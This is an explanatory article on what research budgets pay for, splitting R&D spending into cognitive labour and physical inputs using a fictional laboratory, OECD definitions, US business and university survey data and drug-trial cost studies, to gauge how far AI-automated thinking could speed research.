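# What research budgets pay for, and how far automating the thinking could speed research up

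## What a research budget buys and why the split matters

Research and development (R&D) is work to discover new things and put existing knowledge to new uses. Governments, companies and universities spend part of their R&D money on people to do the thinking, and the rest on what the thinking depends on, such as instruments, chemicals, animals, buildings, electricity, and people who handle samples and run machines. As AI systems take on more of the reading, coding, analysis and writing in research, economists have begun to ask how much faster research could go if that work cost nothing. The answer depends heavily on how much of research is thinking today, and on how far thinking can substitute for the rest.

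### One laboratory's year

A fictional cell-biology laboratory at a university has six people and a budget of $1 million a year. Its prices are also fictional, and the figures are round to keep the arithmetic easy. The university covers rent and general administration, so neither appears in the budget.

| Budget line | Cost | What the money buys | Official type of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | $180,000 | Cognitive labour | Labour costs |
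| Data analyst | $100,000 | Cognitive labour | Labour costs |
| Two postdoctoral researchers | $170,000 | Half cognitive, half hands-on labour | Labour costs |
| Two technicians | $140,000 | A quarter cognitive, three quarters hands-on labour | Labour costs |
| New microscope | $110,000 | Equipment | Capital expenditure |
| Service contracts for instruments | $30,000 | Equipment | Other current costs |
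| Chemicals, cell cultures, plasticware | $120,000 | Materials | Other current costs |
| Mice | $60,000 | Materials | Other current costs |
| DNA sequencing by an outside facility | $50,000 | Running of experiments | Other current costs |
| Animal housing, electricity, waste disposal | $40,000 | Running of experiments | Other current costs |

Cognitive labour comes to $400,000, hands-on labour to $190,000, materials to $180,000, equipment to $140,000 and the running of experiments to $90,000.

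Cognitive labour here means research work that needs no physical presence, such as reading, designing studies, writing code, analysing data and drafting papers. Roughly, it is work someone could do from another city with a laptop. Everything else is a physical input, including the hands-on work of technicians and postdoctoral researchers. The computing that runs experiments also counts as a physical input. Training an AI model, for example, uses processors and electricity much as a mouse study uses mice and cages, and a cleverer researcher would still have to pay for them.

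The least reliable numbers in the table are those that split a salary between kinds of work. If the postdoctoral researchers spent three quarters of their time at the bench instead of half, the figure for cognitive labour would drop to about $358,000, but the laboratory's accounts would look the same.

### How official statistics divide the same money

National statistical offices follow the rules in the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The manual is named after the Italian town where national experts met in 1963 to agree on the first version. The 2015 edition remains the working standard. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, still drew its main concepts from it in documentation it certified in April 2026.

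The manual's chapter on scope, OECD's *Concepts and definitions for identifying R&D* (2015), describes R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of that knowledge. To qualify, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A special programme of blood tests for patients on a new drug counts as R&D, but routine blood tests for a medical check do not. The chapter also treats human input as inherent to creativity, so every R&D project needs a researcher. Read literally, this would exclude research without any human researcher from the statistics, which hardly matters for past figures but could matter for future ones.

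The OECD divides an organisation's spending on in-house R&D into current and capital expenditure, and current expenditure into labour costs and other current costs. Labour costs are the wages and salaries of employees who contribute directly to R&D, plus bonuses, stock options, holiday pay, pension contributions and payroll taxes. Other current costs include materials, electricity, journals, short-term software licences, rented equipment and a proportionate share of overheads such as cleaning and security. Capital expenditure is spending on assets that the organisation will use in R&D for more than a year: land and buildings, machinery and equipment, software, and intellectual property such as purchased patents.

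Published tables are often coarser than this. OECD's *Research and Development Statistics* (2015) lists only four types of cost: labour, other current costs, land and buildings, and instruments and equipment. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's statistical centre, NCSES, asks companies about types of R&D cost, such as salaries and fringe benefits, and about capital expenditure on R&D.

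Under the official rules, the fictional laboratory has labour costs of $590,000, other current costs of $300,000 and capital expenditure of $110,000. Experiments have no category of their own. The laboratory spends $600,000 on physical inputs, nearly all of it for experiments, and that sum is spread across all three categories: $190,000 of bench work under labour costs, the whole $300,000 of other current costs, and the $110,000 microscope under capital expenditure.

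"Experimental development", the D in R&D, is a type of work rather than a type of expense. In an OECD example, chemists who study a class of polymerisation reactions are doing basic research, those who tune one reaction to yield a polymer with given properties are doing applied research, and those who scale the tuned process up beyond the laboratory are doing experimental development. All three groups need both salaries and materials, so a country's spending on experimental development doesn't show what its experiments cost.

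Salaries are harder to divide between thinking and hands-on work. The manual sorts R&D staff into researchers, technicians and other supporting staff, but researchers and technicians both do both kinds of work. According to OECD's task lists, researchers conduct experiments and tests as well as developing theories, and technicians search the literature, prepare computer programs and make calculations as well as running experiments and repairing equipment. Even if a country reported pay separately for each group, as OECD suggests might be useful, it still wouldn't know how much of that pay was for thinking.

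Labour costs also don't cover all the thinking. Suppose the data analyst were a self-employed contractor. Her $100,000 would move to other current costs, under "external R&D personnel", and the labour share of the budget would fall from 59 to 49 per cent with no change in who did what. The same happens with a doctoral student who works in the laboratory on an outside grant, and with the staff of a university's central library or computer department. Programmers' pay can also count as capital expenditure, because the manual puts there the production costs, including labour, of software that an organisation writes for its own long-term use in research. Software is difficult to classify because it is often both a tool of R&D and its product. After widespread requests, the OECD drafted extra guidance, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025).

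Statisticians record the full price of the microscope in the year the laboratory buys it and leave out depreciation, its loss of value as it ages. With everything else unchanged, the laboratory's labour share would be 59 per cent in that year and 66 per cent in the next. Such purchases should largely even out across a whole country, but one year's split can mislead for a single laboratory or company. The cost of a building may also be missing from a university's books if a government agency provides it free of charge, and the OECD advises statisticians to consider estimating a rent.

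The labour share in official figures is still useful as a rough upper limit on the cognitive share, the fraction of spending that pays for cognitive labour. Labour costs cover bench work as well as thinking, so the labour share will usually be the larger of the two. The limit is rough mainly because labour costs leave out the pay of some contractors, students and programmers.

### If thinking became free

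The split matters because it shows what a laboratory would still have to buy if thinking became free. The fictional laboratory would still need to spend $600,000 on bench work, instruments, materials and experiments. It is harder to say how much this would limit progress, which depends partly on whether the laboratory keeps the same number of mice and technicians or spends the $400,000 it has saved on more of them.

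Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" and work out which other factors become limiting once intelligence is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) builds a model from that idea in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. He expects these returns to vary widely by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experiments, he thinks the gain may be modest.

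A speedup is the rate of progress after a change divided by the rate before it. Someone who solves six crossword clues an hour with a dictionary, and three without, has a speedup of two. Both rates have to be measured on the same clues, because the last few in any crossword tend to be hard. Similarly, in research, each discovery can make the next one harder or easier to reach, so economists compare the two rates at the same state of knowledge.

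A ceiling is the speedup that research approaches but never passes as thinking becomes unlimited and free. If a bakery's staff shape 20 loaves an hour and its oven can bake 40, hiring more people to shape dough can at most double its output, even if it hires a thousand.

Whether research has a ceiling, and how low it is, depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. The elasticity between butter and margarine is high because a cook who runs out of butter can usually use margarine. But extra butter does little for a cook without an oven, so the elasticity between those two is low. When the elasticity between thinking and physical inputs is below 1, the physical inputs set a ceiling. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, because enough additional thinking could in principle make up for any shortage of experiments. Real research presumably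 includes both easy and hard substitutions. A good simulation can replace many of an engineer's prototypes, but a doctor who wants to know how patients fare five years after a treatment has few alternatives to following them.

### Shares of cost, of tasks and of time

People who say that AI could do, for instance, 40 per cent of research may mean 40 per cent of its cost, its tasks or the time it takes. These shares can differ widely, even for the same project.

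The share of research tasks that an AI system completes depends partly on how someone divides the work. Jones describes the PaperBench benchmark, whose developers broke the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 individually gradable tasks. Another team could divide the same work into 500 tasks, or 50,000, and the share the system completed might change. Tasks also vary in time and cost, from quick and cheap ones to those that take a year's salary.

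Jones's model gives a deeper reason for the gap between tasks and money. He treats research as a collection of tasks that hold one another back, some done by machines and the others by people. In one of his illustrations, machines do half the tasks but take a third of the spending. Machines that are good at their tasks do them cheaply, and a sensible team spends the savings on the tasks that are still slow and expensive. With the degree of mutual dependence Jones uses in that illustration, his equations produce the one-third share when a dollar spent on machines achieves four times as much as a dollar spent on people. If it achieved a hundred times as much, machines would still do half the tasks but would take only about 9 per cent of the money. People may therefore take most of the budget while doing a minority of the tasks.

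Thinking can take up a different share of a study's time than of a laboratory's budget. Suppose the fictional laboratory runs a study of ageing in mice that lasts 50 weeks: 6 to plan it, 36 while the animals grow old, and 8 to analyse the results and write them up. Thinking takes 28 per cent of that time, against 40 per cent of the laboratory's budget. With instant thinking, the study would still last 36 weeks. More money could not make the mice age faster, but it could pay for more colonies, so that the laboratory could run several studies at once. This helps much less where each study has to build on the result of the one before, and time may then limit progress more than the budget does. Other delays cost almost nothing but still hold up work. Jones mentions the case of economists who want to use confidential American census records and first have to obtain approval from the Census Bureau.

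Under Amdahl's law, computer science's rule for the time version of this problem, the gain from speeding up one part of a program depends on the fraction of running time that part originally took. The same formula can be applied to research with a share of cost in place of the share of time, but the result then measures how much research a budget buys and is little guide to how long any one project lasts.

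This section covers each input's share of cost, for two reasons. First, organisations keep accounts of their spending, but hardly any keep comparable records of tasks or waiting times. Second, in Jones's economic model, the effect of a small improvement in an input is proportional to that input's share of spending. If machines account for a third of the budget, making them 1 per cent more productive raises the rate of progress by about a third of 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, making thinking 1 per cent more productive in the fictional laboratory would raise the rate by 0.4 per cent.

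Estimating the effect of a large improvement in thinking requires the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other inputs, as well as thinking's share of the budget. When a shortage of one input limits what the others can contribute, thinking takes up less of the budget as it gets cheaper, so each further improvement matters less. The elasticity determines how quickly this happens. The result also assumes that a research team spends its money where it does the most good at current prices. A laboratory whose grant reserves fixed sums for salaries and equipment may be unable to do that, in which case its cost shares will be a poorer guide to the value of more thinking.

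## What national R&D surveys show

The American government's annual Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey measures how much companies spend on R&D and what they spend it on. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) runs it with the Census Bureau, and the law requires companies to answer. It covers for-profit, nonfarm companies with ten or more employees in the United States. These companies performed $722 billion of R&D in 2023, 77 per cent of the $937 billion national total reported in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*.

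About 79 per cent of the companies' money went on experimental development and 6 per cent on basic research. The survey is therefore a better guide to the cost of developing products than of doing basic science.

### What American companies buy

NCSES asks companies separately about R&D they pay for themselves and R&D that customers or the government pay them to do. The table below adds the two sets of answers in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. It leaves out what companies pay other organisations to do R&D, because NCSES counts that work under the organisation that does it.

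| Type of cost | 2023, $ billion | Share, 2023 | Share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 387.6 | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| Stock-based pay | 84.7 | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Temporary and leased staff | 30.6 | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Materials and supplies | 45.5 | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Depreciation | 26.6 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Leased facilities and equipment | 11.9 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Equipment charged as a current expense | 11.8 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
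| Purchased services other than R&D | 25.3 | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Royalties and licences | 4.5 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| All other costs | 93.2 | 12.9% | 14.7% |
| Total | 721.8 | 100% | 100% |

Salaries, stock and temporary staff together came to $503 billion in 2023, or 69.7 per cent of the total. For each full-time-equivalent R&D employee, companies spent on average about $199,000 on salary and benefits, $43,000 on stock and $128,000 on everything else.

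Temporary and leased staff belong in the labour share, even though the OECD's rules put contractors under other current costs. Companies had about 280,000 such workers on R&D in 2023, and NCSES estimates that about 175,000 of them were researchers.

Stock-based pay is harder to classify because the company gives researchers shares or options instead of cash. It is still a real cost, because a company that no longer needed to reward researchers with shares could sell those shares to investors and buy instruments with the money. The OECD also counts stock options as labour costs.

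Materials, depreciation, leases and expensed equipment, the lines that most clearly cover physical inputs, add up to only 13 per cent of spending. This is a minimum for the physical side of research, because the labour lines include hands-on work by technicians and engineers, and purchased services and "all other costs" presumably include some of the cost of running experiments. The survey also has no separate line for rented computing. Still, 13 per cent is low enough to suggest that if thinking were free, most of American companies' remaining R&D costs would be for hands-on labour or things the survey does not itemise.

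The labour share rose from 68.3 per cent in 2022 to 69.7 per cent in 2023, but this probably doesn't mark a trend. Stock-based pay, which grew by 18 per cent, accounts for nearly the whole rise. Reporting also changed in 2023. According to NCSES, some companies reviewed their accounts and removed spending that did not meet the survey's definition of R&D, and the agency will not revise earlier years' figures. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that total business R&D still grew by 4.4 per cent, while "all other costs" fell by almost $9 billion. Some of the removed spending may have been in that category.

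Sampling error is small. NCSES sampled 46,000 companies for 2023 and puts the standard error of the total at about 0.3 per cent. Only 71 per cent of the companies responded, but among firms known to do R&D, those that responded accounted for an estimated 94 per cent of activity. Missing answers matter more, because about 30 per cent of the dollar total comes from estimates that fill gaps in the returns.

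SSTI, an American organisation that follows state and national R&D spending, puts the 2024 total at $765 billion in its *Useful Stats* series. NCSES has scheduled the survey's next release for 29 October 2026.

### Differences between industries

The national average combines industries with very different costs. The table below groups the 2022 cost lines from NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. Labour again means salaries, stock and temporary staff, and the equipment column includes depreciation and leased facilities.

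| Industry | R&D, $ billion | Labour | Materials | Equipment and facilities | Services and licences | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing and hosting | 49.4 | 84.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| Software publishing | 50.3 | 80.3% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Semiconductors and components | 49.3 | 63.6% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| Motor vehicles and parts | 32.9 | 63.3% | 10.2% | 5.1% | 3.1% | 18.3% |
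| Aerospace | 35.4 | 61.0% | 9.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 25.0% |
| Scientific R&D services | 39.6 | 54.8% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 17.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 116.1 | 54.2% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 21.2% |
| Primary metals | 1.1 | 38.0% | 51.4% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| All industries | 691.5 | 68.3% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 14.7% |

Metals companies come closest to spending their R&D money mainly on physical inputs, with about half going to materials. Paper companies spend 38 per cent on materials and 51 per cent on labour. But the two industries together spent only $2.1 billion on R&D, less than a fiftieth of what pharmaceutical companies spent.

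Semiconductor research needs some of the most expensive equipment in industry, yet equipment and facilities account for less than 7 per cent of its cost and labour for nearly two thirds. This may be partly because chip design is largely computer work. The accounting may also contribute, because the survey includes only a year's depreciation on a machine, and "other" costs are large in this industry too.

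Pharmaceuticals have the largest R&D budget in the table and a labour share 14 percentage points below the average. They differ from the other industries mainly in the 30 per cent that companies put under services, licences and "other". Some of it may well pay for clinical trials, and some must pay people who work for other organisations. Materials and equipment, such as chemicals and instruments, together take about 16 per cent, much the same as in semiconductors, so they explain less of the low labour share than one might expect.

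Software and internet companies raise the national average labour share. The information industries, which include software publishing, data hosting, telecommunications and web search, spent 82 per cent of their R&D money on labour in 2022. They did about a quarter of all business R&D and granted just over half of all the stock-based pay. Without them, the labour share of American business R&D would have been 63 per cent instead of 68.

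Software also accounts for much of the R&D in other industries. In 2023, about $302 billion of business R&D, or 42 per cent, was for software products or software embedded in other products, although NCSES had to estimate much of that figure. By comparison, the information and computer-services industries spent about $205 billion on R&D of every kind in 2022. Cars, chips and medical devices all contain code, so a carmaker's labour share of 63 per cent is probably an average across software teams, which have few costs besides labour, and engineering teams, which build and crash prototypes.

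Labour's share of R&D spending can depend on who is paying, even within one industry. Makers of search, detection and navigation systems spent 77 per cent of their own R&D money on labour in 2022, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*. Subtracting these figures from those for all the R&D they performed shows that labour took 49 per cent of the R&D money that came from customers, and materials took 32 per cent. Customers in this industry may be more likely to order working prototypes, while the companies pay for more of the early design themselves. The gap was smaller across all industries in 2023, when labour took 71 per cent of spending on R&D that companies funded themselves and 61 per cent on R&D that others funded.

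Labour's share of R&D spending differs little between small and large companies. In 2022 it was 70 per cent at companies with 10 to 49 employees and 69 per cent at those with 25,000 or more. The large companies gave more of that pay as stock, which made up 13 per cent of their R&D costs, compared with 2 per cent at the small companies.

### How bookkeeping changes the labour share

Some differences in how companies keep their books barely affect the national labour share, and others could move it by ten points or more.

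**Depreciation and capital purchases.** NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development (BERD) Survey 2022* (2024) defines a company's R&D expense to include the year's depreciation on laboratories and instruments but not their purchase price. The OECD's rules include the purchase price and exclude depreciation. American companies bought $38.0 billion of capital assets for R&D in 2023, including $23.5 billion of machinery and equipment, and recorded $26.6 billion of depreciation. Replacing depreciation with purchases would raise total R&D spending by 1.6 per cent and lower the labour share from 69.7 to 68.6 per cent.

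So the choice hardly matters for American business as a whole. It would matter much more for a company that was buying equipment several times faster than its existing equipment wore out, because labour would make up a high share of its recorded expenses while most of its cash went to equipment suppliers.

When a biotechnology company pays another firm to run a study, it records a single payment, although much of the money goes on the other firm's salaries. One company's accounts can therefore understate how much of its R&D spending goes on salaries. NCSES avoids this problem in its national totals by counting the work where it takes place.

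The effect is clearest in very small companies, which NCSES covers in a different survey. Firms with one to nine employees spent $7.1 billion on R&D in 2023. According to NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost*, salaries made up 56 per cent of that, and 67 per cent of what remains when payments to others for R&D are left out. For biotechnology research firms of this size, leaving out those payments raises the salary share from 33 to 55 per cent, because they pass 40 per cent of their budgets to outside organisations. A company with three employees and a large research contract may therefore look capital-intensive when it is mostly paying for other people's work.

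Firms that take on research contracts have substantial costs besides labour. In 2023, companies in scientific R&D services spent 54 per cent of the money they received to do R&D for others on labour, based on NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. Those in biotechnology spent 46 per cent on labour and another 17 per cent on services they bought from others.

Some of this contract work may be missing from the statistics. While checking returns, NCSES found contract research organisations and federal contractors that had reported little or no R&D because their accountants had booked it as a cost of sales. It asked the largest to report again. If other returns remain uncorrected, the national labour share is probably a little too high, since contract research has a lower labour share than average.

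**Purchased services.** Companies spent another $25.3 billion in 2023 on services other than R&D. Much of the price of a service usually goes to pay the supplier's workers. Counting the full $25.3 billion as labour would add 3.5 percentage points to the labour share, but that would overstate it, because the price also covers suppliers' rent, equipment and profits.

**Support staff.** American companies counted 187,000 support staff among their R&D employees in 2023, about 9 per cent of the total. The wages of guards, cleaners and canteen workers are probably recorded as overheads instead. Including them would raise the labour share, but hardly any of the added work would be thinking.

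"All other costs" come to $93.2 billion, almost as much as materials, equipment, leases and depreciation combined, and NCSES publishes no breakdown of them. They account for 25 per cent of R&D spending in aerospace, 21 per cent in pharmaceuticals and 10 per cent in software publishing, so they add the most uncertainty in the industries where physical research matters most. Conor Gowder found in an analysis for SSTI that they were already the second-largest cost in manufacturing R&D, after salaries, in 2015–2021, while in other industries stock-based pay came second.

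Without the "other" line, labour makes up 69 per cent of pharmaceutical R&D and 89 per cent of software publishers' R&D. Pharmaceuticals still have a much lower share, but the gap narrows from 26 percentage points to 20. The ranking of industries is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the gaps between them.

### Testing the figure of two thirds

A common rule of thumb is that labour makes up two thirds of the cost of R&D. The American figures for 2023 can give that share, or one well above or below it, depending on how they are added up.

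| What counts as labour and as spending | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Employees' salaries and benefits only; stock left out altogether; capital purchases in place of depreciation | 59.8% |
| Salaries, benefits and stock; capital purchases in place of depreciation | 64.4% |
| Salaries, benefits, stock and temporary staff, with costs as companies report them | 69.7% |
| The same, plus all purchased services | 73.2% |
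| The same, plus a proportional part of the "other" line | 84.0% |

The low figure of about 60 per cent reasonably describes what a finance department pays out in one year, but it understates how much of research is people's work. It leaves out company shares given to staff, counts temporary workers as a bought-in service and includes the full price of new equipment.

The 64 per cent figure comes closest to the OECD's rules. By that measure, other current costs made up about 30 per cent of American business R&D spending and capital expenditure about 5 per cent. These shares are a better basis for comparison with another country's official statistics than the 70 per cent that comes from the survey's own cost lines.

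The high figure of 84 per cent generously assumes that purchased services consist entirely of labour and that "other" costs contain as much labour as the rest of the budget. Contract research firms have a labour share of 54 per cent, which suggests a lower estimate. If labour made up half of purchased services and half of "other" costs, the total would be 78 per cent.

Two thirds is therefore a fair round number for the share of American business R&D spending that pays people under official definitions. The full share that ends up paying people is probably higher. Two thirds is also a poor guide to individual industries, because the share is 80 per cent or more at software companies and in the mid-fifties at drug companies. It is too high a starting figure for judging how much AI could speed up drug development, at least by the drug companies' own accounts.

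The best treatment also depends on the purpose. The higher figures are safer as an upper limit on the cognitive share, because a limit of 60 or 64 per cent could leave out contractors who do cognitive labour. But the higher figures also include more cleaners, drivers and machine operators, so a higher labour share doesn't by itself mean that more of the budget pays for thinking.

### Carrying the figures to other countries

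Companies in some countries report contracting out much more research, relative to what they do themselves, than companies in others. Stifterverband's *Ausgaben für Forschung und Entwicklung der Wirtschaft stagnieren*, based on a survey for the German research ministry, reports that German companies spent €92.9 billion on their own R&D in 2025 and another €32.7 billion on research contracts with other companies, universities and institutes. That is 35 cents of outside research for every euro spent in-house, compared with about 8 cents for every dollar in the United States in 2023. Some of the difference may come from how the two surveys treat payments between companies with the same owner.

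Whatever the cause, the high rate of contracting out makes German labour shares sensitive to whether they are measured against in-house R&D or the whole research budget. If labour accounted for 60 per cent of a company's in-house R&D, and the company contracted out as much as the German average, labour would be only 44 per cent of its whole research budget. At the American rate of contracting out, it would be 56 per cent.

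The split between in-house and outside research can also shift within a year or two. In the German information and communications industry, in-house R&D spending fell by 2 per cent in 2025 while spending on outside research rose by 6.2 per cent. Such a shift can lower labour's share of a company's R&D spending even if the work itself doesn't change.

Wages also differ between countries, often more than the price of a microscope does. German companies spend about €170,000 on in-house R&D for each full-time position. American companies spend $370,000 for each full-time-equivalent R&D employee, including $242,000 on salary, benefits and stock. That $242,000 is probably more than German companies spend per position on pay, materials and equipment combined.

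Wages affect the labour share directly. If everyone in the fictional cell-biology laboratory earned half as much, and mice, chemicals and instruments cost the same, its labour share would fall from 59 to 42 per cent. Cognitive labour would fall from 40 to 28 per cent of the budget, even though the six people would do the same work in the same hours. A low labour share in a low-wage country may therefore reflect researchers' pay more than how much their research depends on equipment.

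Survey coverage probably matters less. The UK's Office for National Statistics redesigned its business R&D survey because earlier versions had missed many small and medium-sized companies (*Business enterprise research and development, UK*). Such a gap can badly distort the estimate of a country's total R&D spending, but it would have changed the split between labour and other costs only slightly if British companies resemble American ones, whose labour share is nearly the same at the smallest and largest firms.

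## What laboratories, drug trials and large facilities spend money on

Universities spend a much larger share of their R&D money on basic research than companies do. They also report overhead separately, so their figures show what a laboratory costs beyond its staff and supplies.

### University laboratories

NCSES surveys American universities every year in its Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) Survey. The table below uses NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*, which covers universities and colleges that spend at least $1 million a year on R&D. The last column leaves out money that universities passed on to other organisations, because a university that receives such money also reports it as its own spending.

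| Type of cost | Fiscal 2024, $ billion | Share | Share without money passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 51.5 | 43.8% | 48.1% |
| Indirect costs (overhead) | 26.2 | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Other direct costs | 25.5 | 21.7% | 23.8% |
| Money passed to other organisations | 10.5 | 8.9% | – |
| Capitalised equipment | 3.6 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Software | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Total | 117.6 | 100% | 100% |

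Universities reported nearly all of these figures themselves. NCSES estimated 0.6 per cent of the salary figure and 3.6 per cent of other direct costs, according to its *Imputed amounts for higher education R&D expenditures*. Missing responses therefore matter much less here than in the business survey.

The labour share at universities, 48 per cent, is well below the 64 to 70 per cent at American companies. Much of the difference comes from overhead. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* says overhead covers things such as running and maintaining research buildings, purchasing and payroll departments, and libraries. Some of that money goes on wages, but the survey doesn't show how much. If half of overhead went on wages, the labour share would be 60 per cent. Universities also rely heavily on doctoral students and postdoctoral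 researchers, who earn much less than scientists in companies.

Grant budgets leave out some overhead. The Association of American Universities (AAU) puts overhead at 25 to 33 per cent of a typical federal grant, but universities also paid $7.1 billion of overhead in 2024 that no funder reimbursed, 27 per cent of the total. An estimate based only on grant records would miss that money and overstate the labour share.

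The fictional cell-biology laboratory's budget includes no overhead, so the best comparison is with universities' direct costs. Excluding overhead and money they passed on, universities spent 64 per cent on salaries, 4 per cent on equipment and 32 per cent on everything else. The laboratory, which bought a microscope that year, spent 59 per cent on salaries, 11 per cent on equipment and 30 per cent on everything else.

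Overhead changes cognitive labour's share of the cost more. At the universities' average rate, it would add about $320,000 to the laboratory's $1 million, and cognitive labour's share would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. If thinking were free, the laboratory would save part of the overhead, such as office space and payroll work for the lead scientist and the analyst, but little on the laboratory building.

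Differences in overhead can also look like differences in how universities do research. Salaries made up 45 per cent of R&D spending at public universities in 2024 and 41 per cent at private ones. Excluding overhead and money passed on to other organisations, the shares were 64 and 63 per cent.

The labour share stayed between 42 and 45 per cent of total spending from 2010 to 2024, while spending almost doubled in cash terms. It was highest in fiscal 2021, after universities had closed many laboratories because of the pandemic. In fiscal 2020 salaries rose by 6 per cent, but other direct costs, which include supplies and travel, fell by 3 per cent. A laboratory that stops experimenting but keeps its staff spends a larger share of its money on labour, although it probably achieves less.

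### Equipment by field

NCSES breaks down universities' equipment spending by field, but not their salaries. The next table shows the amounts in NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures* as a share of each field's total R&D spending, which NCSES reports separately.

| University field | R&D in fiscal 2024, $ billion | Equipment share |
|---|---|---|
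| Chemistry | 2.5 | 8.3% |
| Physics | 3.1 | 7.7% |
| Materials science | 0.3 | 7.1% |
| Engineering | 19.3 | 5.6% |
| Astronomy and astrophysics | 1.1 | 4.4% |
| Computer and information sciences | 4.0 | 4.1% |
| Earth, atmospheric and ocean sciences | 4.4 | 3.2% |
| Biology and biomedical sciences | 20.8 | 3.1% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 1.2 | 1.8% |
| Health sciences | 38.5 | 1.3% |
| Economics | 0.8 | 0.5% |
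| All fields | 117.6 | 3.1% |

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use the 2020 survey to put equipment at 14 per cent of R&D spending in chemistry and 15 per cent in physics and materials science. They say they divided each field's capital expenditure by its total R&D spending. But the same calculation with the 2020 amounts in NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures for equipment* and *Higher education R&D expenditures in the physical sciences* gives about half those shares: 7.1 per cent for chemistry, 7.6 for physics and 7.8 for materials science.

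The published figures are about twice the recalculated ones in all three fields. The cause is unclear, but a double count seems possible. Dividing by direct costs alone would close only part of the gap, raising the chemistry figure to about 9 per cent if chemists paid overhead at the average rate. Besiroglu and colleagues also estimate that equipment and software take roughly 4 per cent of direct spending across all fields. This estimate does match the survey figure, which was 4.2 per cent in 2024.

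Even chemists and physicists at American universities spend less than a tenth of their R&D money on equipment. Their total spending on physical things, including supplies and buildings, is higher. Universities count an item as equipment only if it costs more than a set amount, commonly $5,000 in these years, so a cheaper pump or balance goes under other direct costs, along with solvents and gases. Building costs are counted mainly in overhead.

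Astronomy has a lower equipment share than chemistry partly because universities don't buy most of the telescopes their astronomers use. Separate national observatories run many of them. The National Radio Astronomy Observatory, for example, spent $129 million on R&D in fiscal 2025, more than twice what all universities spent on astronomy equipment in 2024.

Federal agencies funded 55 per cent of university R&D in 2024 but only half of the equipment. Universities, donors, states and companies paid for the rest, so federal grant data understate the share of research spending that goes to equipment.

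Equipment's share of spending is a poor measure of how much a field depends on physical work. That share is about as low in the health sciences as in mathematics, but medical researchers need patients, and staff to examine and treat them. Ohio State University alone supports more than 3,000 active clinical trials, according to radio station WOWO's *Ohio State Ranks 11th Nationally With Record $1.68 Billion in Research Spending*.

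### Drug development

A new drug goes through laboratory and animal tests before companies try it in people. Phase 1 trials then check its safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for a suitable dose and early signs that it works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group.

For *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) collected confidential cost data from ten companies on 106 drugs. They estimated that companies spent $1.4 billion in 2013 prices for each drug that won approval, including the cost of drugs that failed. Of this, $430 million (31 per cent) went on work before human trials and $965 million (69 per cent) on the trials.

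The cost per drug rises steeply between phases, but fewer drugs reach the later ones. Phase 1 cost $25 million on average, phase 2 $59 million and phase 3 $255 million. Of every 100 drugs that entered phase 1, about 60 reached phase 2, 21 reached phase 3 and 12 won approval. For all 100 drugs, that comes to $2.5 billion in phase 1, $3.5 billion in phase 2 and $5.4 billion in phase 3. Phase 3 therefore accounts for about 47 per cent of all trial spending, but 75 per cent of the spending on a drug that completes all three phases.

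The study is better known for a higher figure of $2.6 billion per approved drug. The extra $1.2 billion is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. It isn't spent on staff time or materials, so it doesn't belong in a breakdown of R&D spending. But it measures the cost of delay, which faster research would reduce.

Other methods give much lower totals. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US, 2000-2018* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) combined public and commercial data and estimated a cost of $516 million per drug in 2018 prices, including failures but not the cost of capital. Without failures the figure was $173 million, so about two thirds of the money went on drugs that never reached patients. Whether AI can reduce that waste is a separate question from how much thinking a trial requires.

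Neither study divides its total into labour and physical inputs. An earlier study, *Key cost drivers of pharmaceutical clinical trials in the United States* (Sertkaya, Wong and colleagues, 2016), comes closer by breaking down the costs of individual trials. It used data from Medidata, a company that supplies software for trials. Depending on the phase, clinical procedures made up 15 to 22 per cent of a trial's cost, administrative staff 11 to 29 per cent, and site monitoring 9 to 14 per cent. These were the three largest items apart from hospitals' overhead and the drug companies' own monitoring costs.

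All three consist largely of labor. The price of a clinical procedure, such as a scan or a blood test, includes the radiographer's or nurse's time as well as the machine. In site monitoring, staff visit hospitals to check that the trial's data match patients' medical records. The study also has separate lines for physicians' and nurses' time.

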